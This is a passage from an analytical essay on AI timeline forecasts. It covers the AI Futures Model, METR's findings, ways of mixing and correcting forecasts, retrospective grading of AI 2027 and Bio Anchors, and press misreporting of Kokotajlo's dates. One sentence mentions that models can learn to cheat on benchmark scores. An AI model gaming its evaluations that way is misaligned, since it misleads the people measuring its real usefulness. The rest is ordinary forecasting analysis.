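Even if METR is entirely right, its evidence is about AI research. The project's forecast for TED-AI also requires the step from SAR to TED-AI to be quick. Suppose "likely" means a 70% chance of SAR in 2027, and the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50%, the middle of the project's range. Since TED-AI comes after SAR in the model, this implies a 71% chance that TED-AI follows by the end of 2027 if SAR arrives that year. If that second chance is only 25%, the chance of TED-AI before 2028 falls to about 18%.

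Tadepalli argues that METR's findings give no reason to prefer one of these numbers to the other. In the AI Futures Model, the step from SAR to TED-AI is another advance in AI research, so faster research brings it closer. People who expect a long wait think a lack of data from other fields will delay it. Someone holding either view could have predicted METR's results.

The variant by ronbodkin shows how much depends on this disagreement. It divides research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large training run. AI can practise this because the large run soon shows whether the judgement was right. The second is judging whether a better score means the model is more useful in the real world. This is harder to learn because usefulness is hard to measure, models can learn to cheat on the scores, and the real test takes place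 outside the company.

In the AI Futures Model, taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The variant keeps this rate for the first skill but cuts it to 0.5 for the second, so an improvement that took one year at that pace now takes six. This change alone moves the date from June 2027 to February 2029. The delay is less than two years because progress keeps speeding up. Nobody has measured the rate for the second skill, so neither date has much support from data. But a critic who accepts the rest of the model would need to argue for a very low rate to push TED-AI into the 2030s.

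Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give broader reasons to expect delay in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also expect the slow pace at which people and organisations change to limit how quickly AI has effects.

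The gap in open-ended work could delay TED-AI itself, since top experts do a great deal of such work. Slow organisations would mostly delay what happens afterwards, because the project's test for TED-AI is whether AI *could* automate nearly all remote jobs, and an AI can pass that test before most employers adopt it. Slow organisations would delay TED-AI itself only if AI needs to work inside them to learn what experts know.

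Mowshowitz doubts the earlier step, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. METR's report changed his view only a little, because he had already expected much of what it found. If we take his figure as 45% and keep the 71% for the second step, the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 32%, just below the project's range. His view is much closer to the project's than the view of someone who accepts the SAR forecast but doubts the next step.

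The step to superintelligence again depends on the feedback condition. People concluded from METR's findings that AI will automate its own research sooner, and that progress will keep accelerating once it has. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the evidence strong for the first conclusion and moderate for the second.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages:

- **More capable AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have added a surprising amount of labour.
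- **More labour raises total research effort.** Here Davidson has changed little. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still cap progress at several times today's pace.
- **More effort produces more capable AI.** Davidson thinks this effect is a bit stronger than before, since some of the recent progress seems to have come from improvements being easier to find.

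Someone who doubts the first stage still has to explain why progress sped up. If AI didn't supply the labour, ordinary effort must have achieved more than expected, which strengthens the case for the third stage. Davidson grants that this doesn't follow if hiring or experimental compute also grew unusually fast. That is Tadepalli's explanation, and if it is right, METR's findings are much weaker evidence for an explosion.

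Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way" and is less convinced of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Cotra notes that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, which gives that extrapolation some support. But METR wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

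Testing *r* directly would require knowing whether software progress keeps accelerating when experimental compute grows only at its old rate. Anthropic could compare software progress with experimental compute, but according to 凤凰网, the public version of METR's report omits the estimates of algorithmic progress and the key research inputs.

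## Correcting a model's output and checking past forecasts

Every model of AI progress leaves something out, so forecasters adjust the date it gives before making a forecast of their own. The AI Futures Project calls the result an all-things-considered forecast. These adjustments rest mostly on judgement and can move a date by years.

### From the model's date to the forecaster's own

In January 2026, Lifland moved the same model's median for the Automated Coder (AC) about 1.5 years later and its median for TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier, according to the AI Futures Project. His TED-AI median was January 2035, so the model's must have been around mid-2036. These corrections narrowed the gap between the AC and TED-AI medians by about three years.

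Lifland moved TED-AI earlier because he thought the model made progress after AC too slow. In the model, AI speeds up software work but doesn't design better chips or automate the wider economy, both of which would increase the supply of computing power. These effects matter mainly once AI can do most of the work itself, so including them moves TED-AI earlier without changing AC much.

In August 2026 he still put AC later than the model did, for two reasons. The model assumed that training data would improve in step with algorithms, and he guessed that modelling data separately would delay AC a little. He also allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same in April 2025, when he put the superhuman coder in 2030 although the model's date was December 2028. In August 2026 he thought that 2030 looked more accurate, but he made a smaller correction this time because the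 new model was better tested.

Three months later, all the project's authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is more capable than a superhuman coder, to arrive in 2027. If it does, the uncorrected date of December 2028 for the coder was too late, and Lifland's correction made the error larger. In August he could compare his correction only with newer forecasts, because no superhuman coder had arrived yet.

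Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August forecast, adjusted the model's probabilities instead of its dates. The model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project reports that Halstead thought this was too confident and used 60% and 80%. His change nearly doubles the chance that AC arrives after January 2035. The same figures result from giving 80% of the weight to the model and 20% to a view on which AC has only a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

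Halstead also adjusted the step from AC to TED-AI inside each simulated run. To allow for AI that improves hardware, Halstead gave each run a maximum length for this step, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. An eight-year step therefore has a one in four chance of being cut to two years and the same chance of being cut to five. Halstead also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months, since some stages of real research may be impossible to speed up.

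### Leaving room for other models

A forecaster can allow for a model's errors more systematically by mixing its results with other forecasts. Suppose the forecaster gives 60% weight to the model, 30% to a slower alternative in which AI must gather much of its data in the world, and 10% to something nobody has thought of. The model's distribution is a lognormal with a median of 4 years and σ = 0.7. The slower alternative has a median of 12 years and the same spread. The forecaster gives the unknown case a median of 20 years and σ = 1.5, so its 80% interval runs from 3 to 137 years.

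The forecaster averages the probabilities at each date, using the weights. The chance of arrival within six years is:

0.6 × 72% + 0.3 × 16% + 0.1 × 21% ≈ 50%

The median is therefore six years. A weighted average of the three medians would give eight years, which is wrong.

| Forecast | 10% date (years) | Median (years) | 90% date (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.6 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| 70% model, 30% slower alternative | 1.9 | 5.4 | 17.6 |
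| 60% model, 30% slower alternative, 10% unknown | 2.0 | 6.0 | 23.5 |

Allowing for other possibilities delays the 10% date by four months, the median by two years and the 90% date by almost fourteen years. In the model alone, 99% of the probability falls within the first 23 years, so the 90% date depends almost entirely on the other two parts of the mixture, which cover what the model leaves out and which the forecaster knows least about.

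Unknown errors can also make a model predict progress that is too slow. The August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that its authors later inferred from METR's report. The 10% for the unknown should therefore cover some early dates too. In this example, it includes a one in ten chance of arrival within three years.

### Combining several people's forecasts

A forecaster can mix people's views in the same way. Ord argues that most of us should have a broad distribution because well-informed people disagree so much. To hold a narrow one, you would have to think that people as well informed as you are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do, although among equals that should happen half the time. Many of these experts also have broad distributions. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

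He suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable choice. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. If we treat each forecast as a lognormal with σ = 1 (a simplification) and weight them equally, the mixture would have a median of 13 years and an 80% interval from 2 to 76 years. Cotra's forecast alone would have the same median but an 80% interval from 4 to 47 years, so mixing makes both very early and very late arrival more likely.

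But disagreement doesn't make every view equally credible. If the shortest forecast gets a weight of 60%, the middle one 30% and the longest 10%, the median of the mixture falls from 13 years to less than 7, and the 90% date from 76 years to 39. Ord's argument supports a broad distribution, but it doesn't determine how much weight each expert should get.

Past accuracy is one possible guide to how much weight each group's forecasts deserve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. What the leaders expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen.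 This is a reason to give superforecasters less weight than their general record suggests. But the comparison covers only one period of rapid progress, in which anyone who always predicts rapid progress would have scored well.

Experts also influence one another. Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he attributes the change at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Anyone who then averaged his forecast with theirs would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

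The result also depends on how the probabilities are averaged. The simplest method is to take their mean, as in the mixtures above. Another is to convert each probability into odds, take the geometric mean of the odds and convert the result back into a probability. If two people give 1% and 10%, the first method gives 5.5% and the second 3.2%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead, the mean hardly changes, at 5.05%, but the second method gives 1.0%. The second method gives much more influence to people who are nearly certain, which is a good idea only if their confidence is justified.

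Epoch AI ran into this problem when it combined five models of AI timelines, using forecasts available in 2022. Its staff gave half the weight to Cotra's model, which had a median of 2052. The weighted mean of all five had a median of 2089 and a 90% date of 3022, because some of the others put a lot of probability on later centuries. Epoch AI warned that the results depended on the staff's weights and even more on the method of averaging. One staff member had given Cotra's model 42% and another 83%. For forecasts based on judgement, Epoch AI averaged the odds instead and got a median of 2045 and a 90% date of 2107, so some of the gap between the two results may come from the method.

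### Where a survey's late dates come from

The same choices affect surveys of AI researchers, which combine thousands of forecasts. The original analysts fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, but a gamma curve has only two parameters and usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the responses. One researcher's 90% chance of arrival within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve. The analysts had measured errors in percentage points, so this counted as a modest error, even though it cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand.

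Adamczewski then replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly. This hardly changed the combined forecast, and neither did several other types of curve. The type of curve can therefore badly distort one person's late dates but have little effect on the average of thousands.

The result depends heavily on how the curves are combined. The original analysts took the mean probability for each year, and Adamczewski took the median. Suppose seven out of ten researchers are sure that machines will be able to do every job by 2100, and the other three are sure it will take more than a thousand years. The median probability for 2100 is then 100%. The mean is 70% and doesn't reach 80% at any point in the next thousand years.

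The real answers were divided in much the same way. Many respondents put the probability of automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100 close to 0%, and many others put it close to 100%. Most thought it nearly certain by 2500, but the mean probability did not reach 80% until 2843. That date reflects how long the most sceptical minority expects to wait, and few of the other respondents would share that view.

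Adamczewski's preferred version takes the median and combines the questions about tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and neither method can correct inconsistent answers. Survey respondents who were asked for the date with a 50% chance that machines could do every task gave a median answer of 20 years away. Other respondents, who were asked for the chance within 20 years, gave a median answer of 30%.

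### A median should slip while nothing happens

In the earlier example of a steady hazard rate, the median moved later even though the forecaster's views had not changed. This also happens with other distributions.

The lognormal with a median of 5 years and σ = 1 puts 18% of its probability in the first two years. If those years pass without the AI arriving, 82% is left. Half of that is 41%, so the new median is where the original cumulative probability reaches 18% + 41% = 59%, which is 6.3 years after the start. The median date has moved 1.3 years later, although the median remaining wait has shortened from 5 years to 4.3. After five years without the AI, the median would still be 4.8 years away.

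The median date slips faster for a mixture than for a single model, because each year without an arrival is also evidence for the mixture's slower parts. In the three-part example, six years without an arrival reduce the weight on the model from 60% to 34% and raise the weight on the slower alternative to 50%. The median is then still six years away, whereas it would be two and a half years away if the forecaster had trusted the model completely.

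The probability for a fixed date is easier to judge. The lognormal gives a 50% chance that the AI will arrive within five years. If it hasn't arrived after two years, the chance that it will arrive by the same date falls to 39%. But there was an 18% chance that it would arrive in those two years, which would have raised the probability to 100%. Weighting the two cases gives 0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 39% = 50%, the original forecast. A good forecaster's probability for a fixed date should therefore stay the same on average. If it keeps moving in one direction, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

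### How two forecasters' medians have moved

The AI Futures Project has collected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, by which it means roughly TED-AI.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
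| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest entries are rough. The project estimated the first two from Kokotajlo's probabilities for 2040, which were 30% and then 40%. The November 2020 entry is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so part of that year's twenty-year drop may come from forecasting a different event.

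Time passing without the event can only move a median later, so a move to an earlier date needs another explanation. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. He had underestimated progress on mathematics and general knowledge tests, and later on a benchmark of AI research tasks. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going earlier would have been 1 in 32, so he was probably updating too slowly. He says he discounted short timelines in 2021 because he thought people who work on AI tend to be biased towards them.

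The later moves in 2025 were also mostly changes of mind. Kokotajlo's median moved about 29 months later between February 2025 and January 2026. On a lognormal with σ = 1, eleven uneventful months account for about five months of that shift. After April 2025, Lifland's median moved 42 months later, and waiting accounts for about two of those months. He first revised it after correcting the model and after METR found that AI had slowed experienced developers down, and again after seeing early results from the new model.

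A forecaster can also change their mind while their median stays the same. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. By the same calculation, it should have slipped by almost a year and a half, so he must have found reasons to expect faster progress that roughly offset the slip.

Both forecasters moved their dates earlier again in 2026. By April, Kokotajlo had changed his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had made a similar change, according to the AI Futures Project. A forecaster who learns something important should make a large revision, but moves of several years within twelve months, first later and then earlier, suggest that their medians can easily be wrong by that much.

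### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters can check whether they are on track without waiting for superintelligence. *AI 2027* predicted computing power, benchmark scores, revenue and other measurable quantities for earlier dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared fifteen of these predictions with what happened in 2025. They calculated a pace for each, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

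Lifland and Kokotajlo got the overall figure of 65% by averaging first within each category and then across categories, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because they are less uncertain about computing power than about what AI will be able to do with it.

To turn a pace into a date, they stretch the scenario's calendar. The scenario reaches AC at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication in April 2025, so:

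wait from April 2025 = 21 months / pace

The choice of average moves the date for AC by seven months, from December 2027 at a pace of 65% to May 2027 at 84%. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Allowing for that moved the forecast for full coding automation to mid-2028 and for superintelligence to mid-2030.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method, which gives dates for AC between March and October 2027. It had by then dropped some older predictions and changed how it graded uplift, so part of the rise from 65% comes from the change in method. Its largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. Public attention doesn't directly affect how fast AI improves, so leaving out that prediction would give a better measure of timing and a somewhat earlier date.

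The project also graded the story's events. It rated the section on early 2026, about coding automation, very accurate. It rated the section on mid-2026 much less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario describes. The leading American companies were also within about two months of one another in 2025, instead of the expected three to nine. A few of the descriptions were already true when the scenario came out, so those successes count for little.

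The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published the individual grades. The larger weakness is that the graded predictions cover only the early part of the scenario. Stretching the calendar assumes that everything after 2026 will be late in the same proportion, but those later events depend on AI speeding up AI research. The pace of benchmark scores and revenue in 2025 is weak evidence of how large that speedup will be.

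### The parameter that Cotra got wrong

There has been more time to check Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors used comparisons with biology, such as the computation in a human brain, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. It then estimated how fast effective compute would grow and calculated when it would reach that amount. The median date was in the early 2050s.

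Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, traces most of the error to one input. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, a threefold improvement. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

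If the milestone needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as the largest training run of 2020, the wait from 2020 is roughly 12 / log₁₀(g) years, where g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

| Assumption | Growth of effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6x a year | 2042 |
| With the actual rate for algorithms only | 8.3x a year | 2033 |
| With all actual rates | 10.7x a year | 2032 |

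Algorithms alone account for more than eight of the ten years. John Crox got a similar result from a fuller calculation. He used Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI that helps with research and had a median of 2043. With the measured growth rates, it gave 2030.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least developed part of the model. The estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, which they can't do for an AI that transforms the world. Even without that adjustment, the rough calculation gives 2038, so most of the error came from the evidence available at the time. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy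 ones like this image recognition task.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, had pointed out that the model used single values for important inputs like this one. It should have used a range, which would have raised the chance it gave to dates as early as today's typical median. The model had put that chance at less than 10%.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that correcting one parameter would have been enough. If Cotra had started with the right figure for algorithms, social pressure to reach a respectable date might have led to changes elsewhere in the model. Scott Alexander replied that Cotra had used practically the only study available, which left little room to choose a convenient number. The reader answered that there was room, because Cotra had later shortened the forecast by changing about five other things. This disagreement can't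 be settled, but it is a reason to write down the inputs before calculating the date.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the broader criticism that averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the method that produced them is disconnected from reality. One of Cotra's anchors was all the computation done by animals during evolution, most of it by nematode worms. Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors hardly matter, because they cancel out and the most plausible anchor gives almost the same date alone. The paper replies that absurd extremes should make us distrust the plausible estimate too, since it came from the same method.

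The critic also thinks the model, which is based on training compute, left out an important cause of progress. Since 2024, AI has improved partly by using more computing power while it answers. If the critic is right, assuming a faster rate of algorithmic progress may give a better date for the wrong reason. I find the case against the algorithm estimate stronger, because people have since measured that rate directly.

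The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but it is still unconfirmed because nobody can check how much effective compute the milestone needs until an AI reaches it.

### What a single arrival can settle

Even AC's arrival will be weak evidence about who forecast it well. In the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo gave AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030 and Lifland gave it about 51%. Someone who trusts the two equally and then sees AC arrive by that date should give Kokotajlo's forecast 64% of the weight, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.51) = 0.64. If AC has not arrived by then, the same calculation gives Lifland's forecast 83%, a larger shift because Kokotajlo's forecast was more confident.

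An outcome can't favor one forecaster over another if both gave it the same probability. Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, so whether it arrives by then is no evidence for either over the other, even though their medians are 14 months apart.

Intermediate predictions can provide more evidence because there are many of them. If ten independent results each fit one forecast 1.5 times as well as another, someone who began undecided should end up 98% confident in the better one. If the ten results overlap so much that they are worth only three independent ones, the figure is 77%. Intermediate predictions help only where the forecasters disagree about them. Two people can predict the same benchmark scores and revenue for years and still disagree about how capable an AI must be to replace a company's engineers.

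A deliberate slowdown would make the comparison even harder. The August forecasts assume there won't be one, so if one happened, a late arrival wouldn't show that the early dates were wrong.

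## Reporting an uncertain date

In January 2026, several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Washington Post's was "The world has a few more years". eWeek published *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) on 7 January. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but by much less than readers of these stories would have concluded.

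### The delay that newspapers reported

The stories were about the model that the AI Futures Project had published at the end of December. The Guardian's article, which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, so this looks like a delay of six or seven years. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also reported that the date for superintelligence had moved from 2027 to 2034, but described this as "about a three-year delay".

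The AI Futures Project soon published a correction that listed five articles, objecting that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. This is a little unfair to the Guardian, whose article called 2027 a "most likely" guess and mentioned that some of the authors had longer timelines.

The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror made a more serious error by comparing the old most likely year with a median-parameter run of the new model. The Washington Post also compared it with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on X. All four papers mistook the results on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the site opened with Lifland's inputs and had a note saying so.

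The AI Futures Project accepts some of the blame. It had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, so a journalist comparing two medians, or two modes, would have had to search for the missing number. It has since changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs. It also wrote to each publication, but only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

Comparing medians with medians gives the true change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about 2.5 years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved about 3.5 years, from 2031 to January 2035. The next table shows how Kokotajlo's 2.5-year change could be mistaken for a seven-year one. Like the project, the table treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

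| Step | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year to his median, both from April 2025 | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
| His median in April 2025 to his median in January 2026 | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 |
| His median for AGI to the date for superintelligence in the newspapers | December 2030 | 2034 | 3.5 |

Only the middle row shows a change of mind, and it makes up about a third of the total. The last row mixes two milestones and two people, because the 2034 date apparently came from the run with Lifland's inputs. That date also wasn't the median of the model's simulations. With his inputs, the median was about mid-2036 even for TED-AI, an earlier milestone.

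The size of the change also depends on the milestone. When a reader described the shift for the Automated Coder (AC) as from 2027 to 2031, an AI Futures Project author replied that their own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

The newspapers' headlines also reported a change in the forecast date of a new AI capability as a change in the date of humanity's destruction, a problem the project did not list. The new forecast contains no date for humanity's destruction, as the Irish Examiner article itself mentions. The scenario had placed that event in mid-2030, in one of its two endings. Mowshowitz separates several events that people call "timelines", including these two and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

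### What a report of a forecast needs

A reader needs seven pieces of information to interpret a forecast like Kokotajlo's. For January 2026, they are:

| Item | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| Milestone | TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Statistic quoted | Median |
| 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 2027, December 2030, after 2050 |
| Conditions | Unclear |
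| Source | His own forecast, after adjusting a model |
| Date of the forecast | January 2026 |
| Where the data end | Tasks that take a person about 30 hours, and a trend measured since 2019 |

Lifland and colleagues only settled the conditions in August, so no journalist could have filled them in before then. When a forecaster hasn't stated the conditions, the best a reporter can do is ask, or tell readers that they are unknown.

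The source of a date matters because a model's forecast can differ from its author's. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model gave a median of late 2030 for AC with Lifland's inputs, while Lifland expected mid-2032. The 90% dates were further apart, at 2062 for the model and 2085 for Lifland. Lifland put the chance that superintelligence would follow AC within three years at 60%, compared with 43% in the model. A story that combined the model's AC date with Lifland's estimate for the later step would match neither forecast.

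A person can report a forecast made before or after deferring to other experts. Ryan Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring, so that people don't end up deferring to views that were themselves formed by deference. His forecast after deferring is a bit wider, and its median is somewhat later. Anyone who averages several people's forecasts needs to know which version each person gave.

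The date a forecast was made matters because these forecasts become outdated within months. Someone who read one of the January stories in April would have learned of a delay that the forecasters had already largely reversed in the AI Futures Project's next update.

The last item shows which of the dates depend on measurements. The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's time-horizon trend began in 2019 and was almost seven years old at the end of 2025, so by this rule it would probably continue until about 2032. Kokotajlo's median falls within that period, but his 90% date is at least eighteen years after it ends. The project runs its simulations into the 2050s but warns that reality becomes more likely to diverge from the model the further they go. A report should therefore present the late dates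 as judgement.

With these items, the Guardian's headline could have been:

*AI forecaster moves even-odds date for expert-level AI from 2028 to 2030*

The line below it could then give the rest of the forecast:

*Daniel Kokotajlo now sees a 10% chance that AI will match top experts by some time in 2027, and a more than 10% chance that this will take until after 2050. It is unclear whether his dates allow for governments slowing AI down.*

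The new headline is only one word longer than the original. "Even-odds" identifies the statistic, and both years are medians from the same person for the same milestone. An editor might reject the new headline because it is duller without a mention of humanity's destruction. But the writer can still include that danger in the article, with its own probability, since the arrival of expert-level AI and a catastrophe are different events.

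### A title that promised too much

Ten months later, the AI Futures Project published a November update whose full title has similar faults, ending "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will "likely" arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

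Whether the title fits these probabilities depends on what "the intelligence explosion" means. The AI Futures Project says that in its model this stage begins once AI has fully automated AI research, which is roughly when a SAR arrives. The forecast for SAR therefore supports a title saying that the explosion will *probably begin* in 2027. But many readers will take "happen" to mean that AI overtakes people in general that year, and the text puts the chance of that anywhere from about one in three to two in three. In some of the model's simulations, the explosion begins but then stalls until companies get more computing power.

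The title also leaves out the condition. Suppose "likely" means a 60% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 19% chance of a slowdown that delays SAR beyond 2027. The overall chance of SAR in 2027 is then 0.81 × 60% ≈ 49%, slightly less likely than not. "Likely" would have to mean at least 62% for the overall chance to exceed one half. The 19% is only an illustration, because it is the Swift Centre panel's estimate for a different question, whether pacing will delay TED-AI by a year or more.

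This omission is especially awkward because Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown in the same post. If governments and companies follow their advice, 2027 may pass without a SAR, and the title will look like a failed prediction even though the forecast in the text allowed for this outcome.

"After all" adds to the confusion by suggesting that the authors once predicted 2027, gave up on it and have now returned to it. They had tried to correct a similar impression in January, when they insisted that they had never been confident of that year. A title such as "AI Will Probably Take Over AI Research in 2027 Unless We Slow It Down" would have been just as urgent and only three words longer.

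### One year, a range or a curve

The next table gives Kokotajlo's January forecast for TED-AI in several formats. The quartiles come from the mixture of two lognormals fitted earlier to his figures.

| Format | The forecast |
|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2028 |
| Median | December 2030 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Quartiles (25%, 50% and 75% dates) | Late 2028, December 2030, 2036 |
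| Chance per US presidential term | 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, 24% later |

A single year is the easiest format to remember and to misread. Toby Ord remarks that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people take it as the date when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He thinks a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's distribution would sum it up as "no idea when it will happen", since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits that this summary understates how informative the forecast is, but he prefers it to "four years".

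A range is better than a single date only if it comes with a probability. One reader of Ord's argument had been telling friends that AI could well transform the world between 2030 and 2040, and worried that this sounded hopelessly vague. That range was too narrow according to Kokotajlo's January forecast. The fitted mixture gives TED-AI a 39% chance of arriving before 2030, a 41% chance of arriving in the 2030s and a 20% chance of arriving later or never.

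Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The second half fits Kokotajlo's forecast well, but "can't rule out" is vague, since people also say it about things with a 1% chance. "About a 40% chance before 2030 and an 80% chance before 2040" is just as short and much clearer.

Another reader proposed giving the 25%, 50% and 75% dates, as American universities do when they publish the range of their students' test scores. The reader who had asked the question thought three numbers would confuse more than nine people in ten, and preferred to give just the outer two. Quartiles are also a poor guide for planning a precaution, because one timed for the 25% date has a one in four chance of coming too late. Adding the 5% and 95% dates fixes this, but a forecaster who thinks there is more than a 5% chance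 that superintelligence never arrives has no 95% date to report.

For a general audience, I prefer the probabilities per presidential term. Readers can understand them without knowing what a percentile is, and they add up to 100%, so the writer can't leave out the late part of the forecast. Officials can also see how likely they are to still be in office when the AI arrives. Other countries could use parliamentary terms or budget periods, but the periods should be similar in length. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the current term has a lower probability than the next partly because only three years of it were left.

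The full curve contains the most information, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. The four newspapers that mixed up Lifland and Kokotajlo had access to the whole model on an interactive website. The curve also looks equally precise everywhere, although the part after 2032 is mostly judgement. Its caption should therefore include the seven items above, and the text next to it should give two or three of its probabilities.

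### How people understand words and numbers

Forecasters also use words such as "likely" in place of numbers. A reader of the AI Futures Project's correction recommended using such words more consistently, and pointed to the literature on "words of estimative probability". That phrase comes from a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA. In 1951, Kent's office had warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

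Kokotajlo used the same phrase in the AI Futures Project's model announcement in December 2025, calling AGI within a decade "a very serious possibility indeed". His median date was about five years away, so he must have meant well over 50%. A reader who understood the phrase as Kent's most cautious colleague did would have taken it to mean 20%.

Some organisations have defined such words, but their definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%, while British intelligence analysts use it for about 55% to 75%. If "likely" in the November forecast means 55%, SAR has a 45% chance of not arriving in 2027, but if it means 90%, which the IPCC's definition also allows, that chance is 10%.

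Mowshowitz calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity will pass a point of no return during 2027. Most readers will understand roughly what he means, but the phrase contradicts itself on the British intelligence scale, where "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50% and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%.

Definitions don't help much if readers have to look them up. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. They gave 223 people 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to the probability word in each sentence.

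People consistently gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%, to mean considerably less, and "very unlikely", which it defines as under 10%, to mean considerably more. Their answers also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Putting the numbers in the sentence brought people's answers closer to the definitions and to one another, whatever their views. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages.

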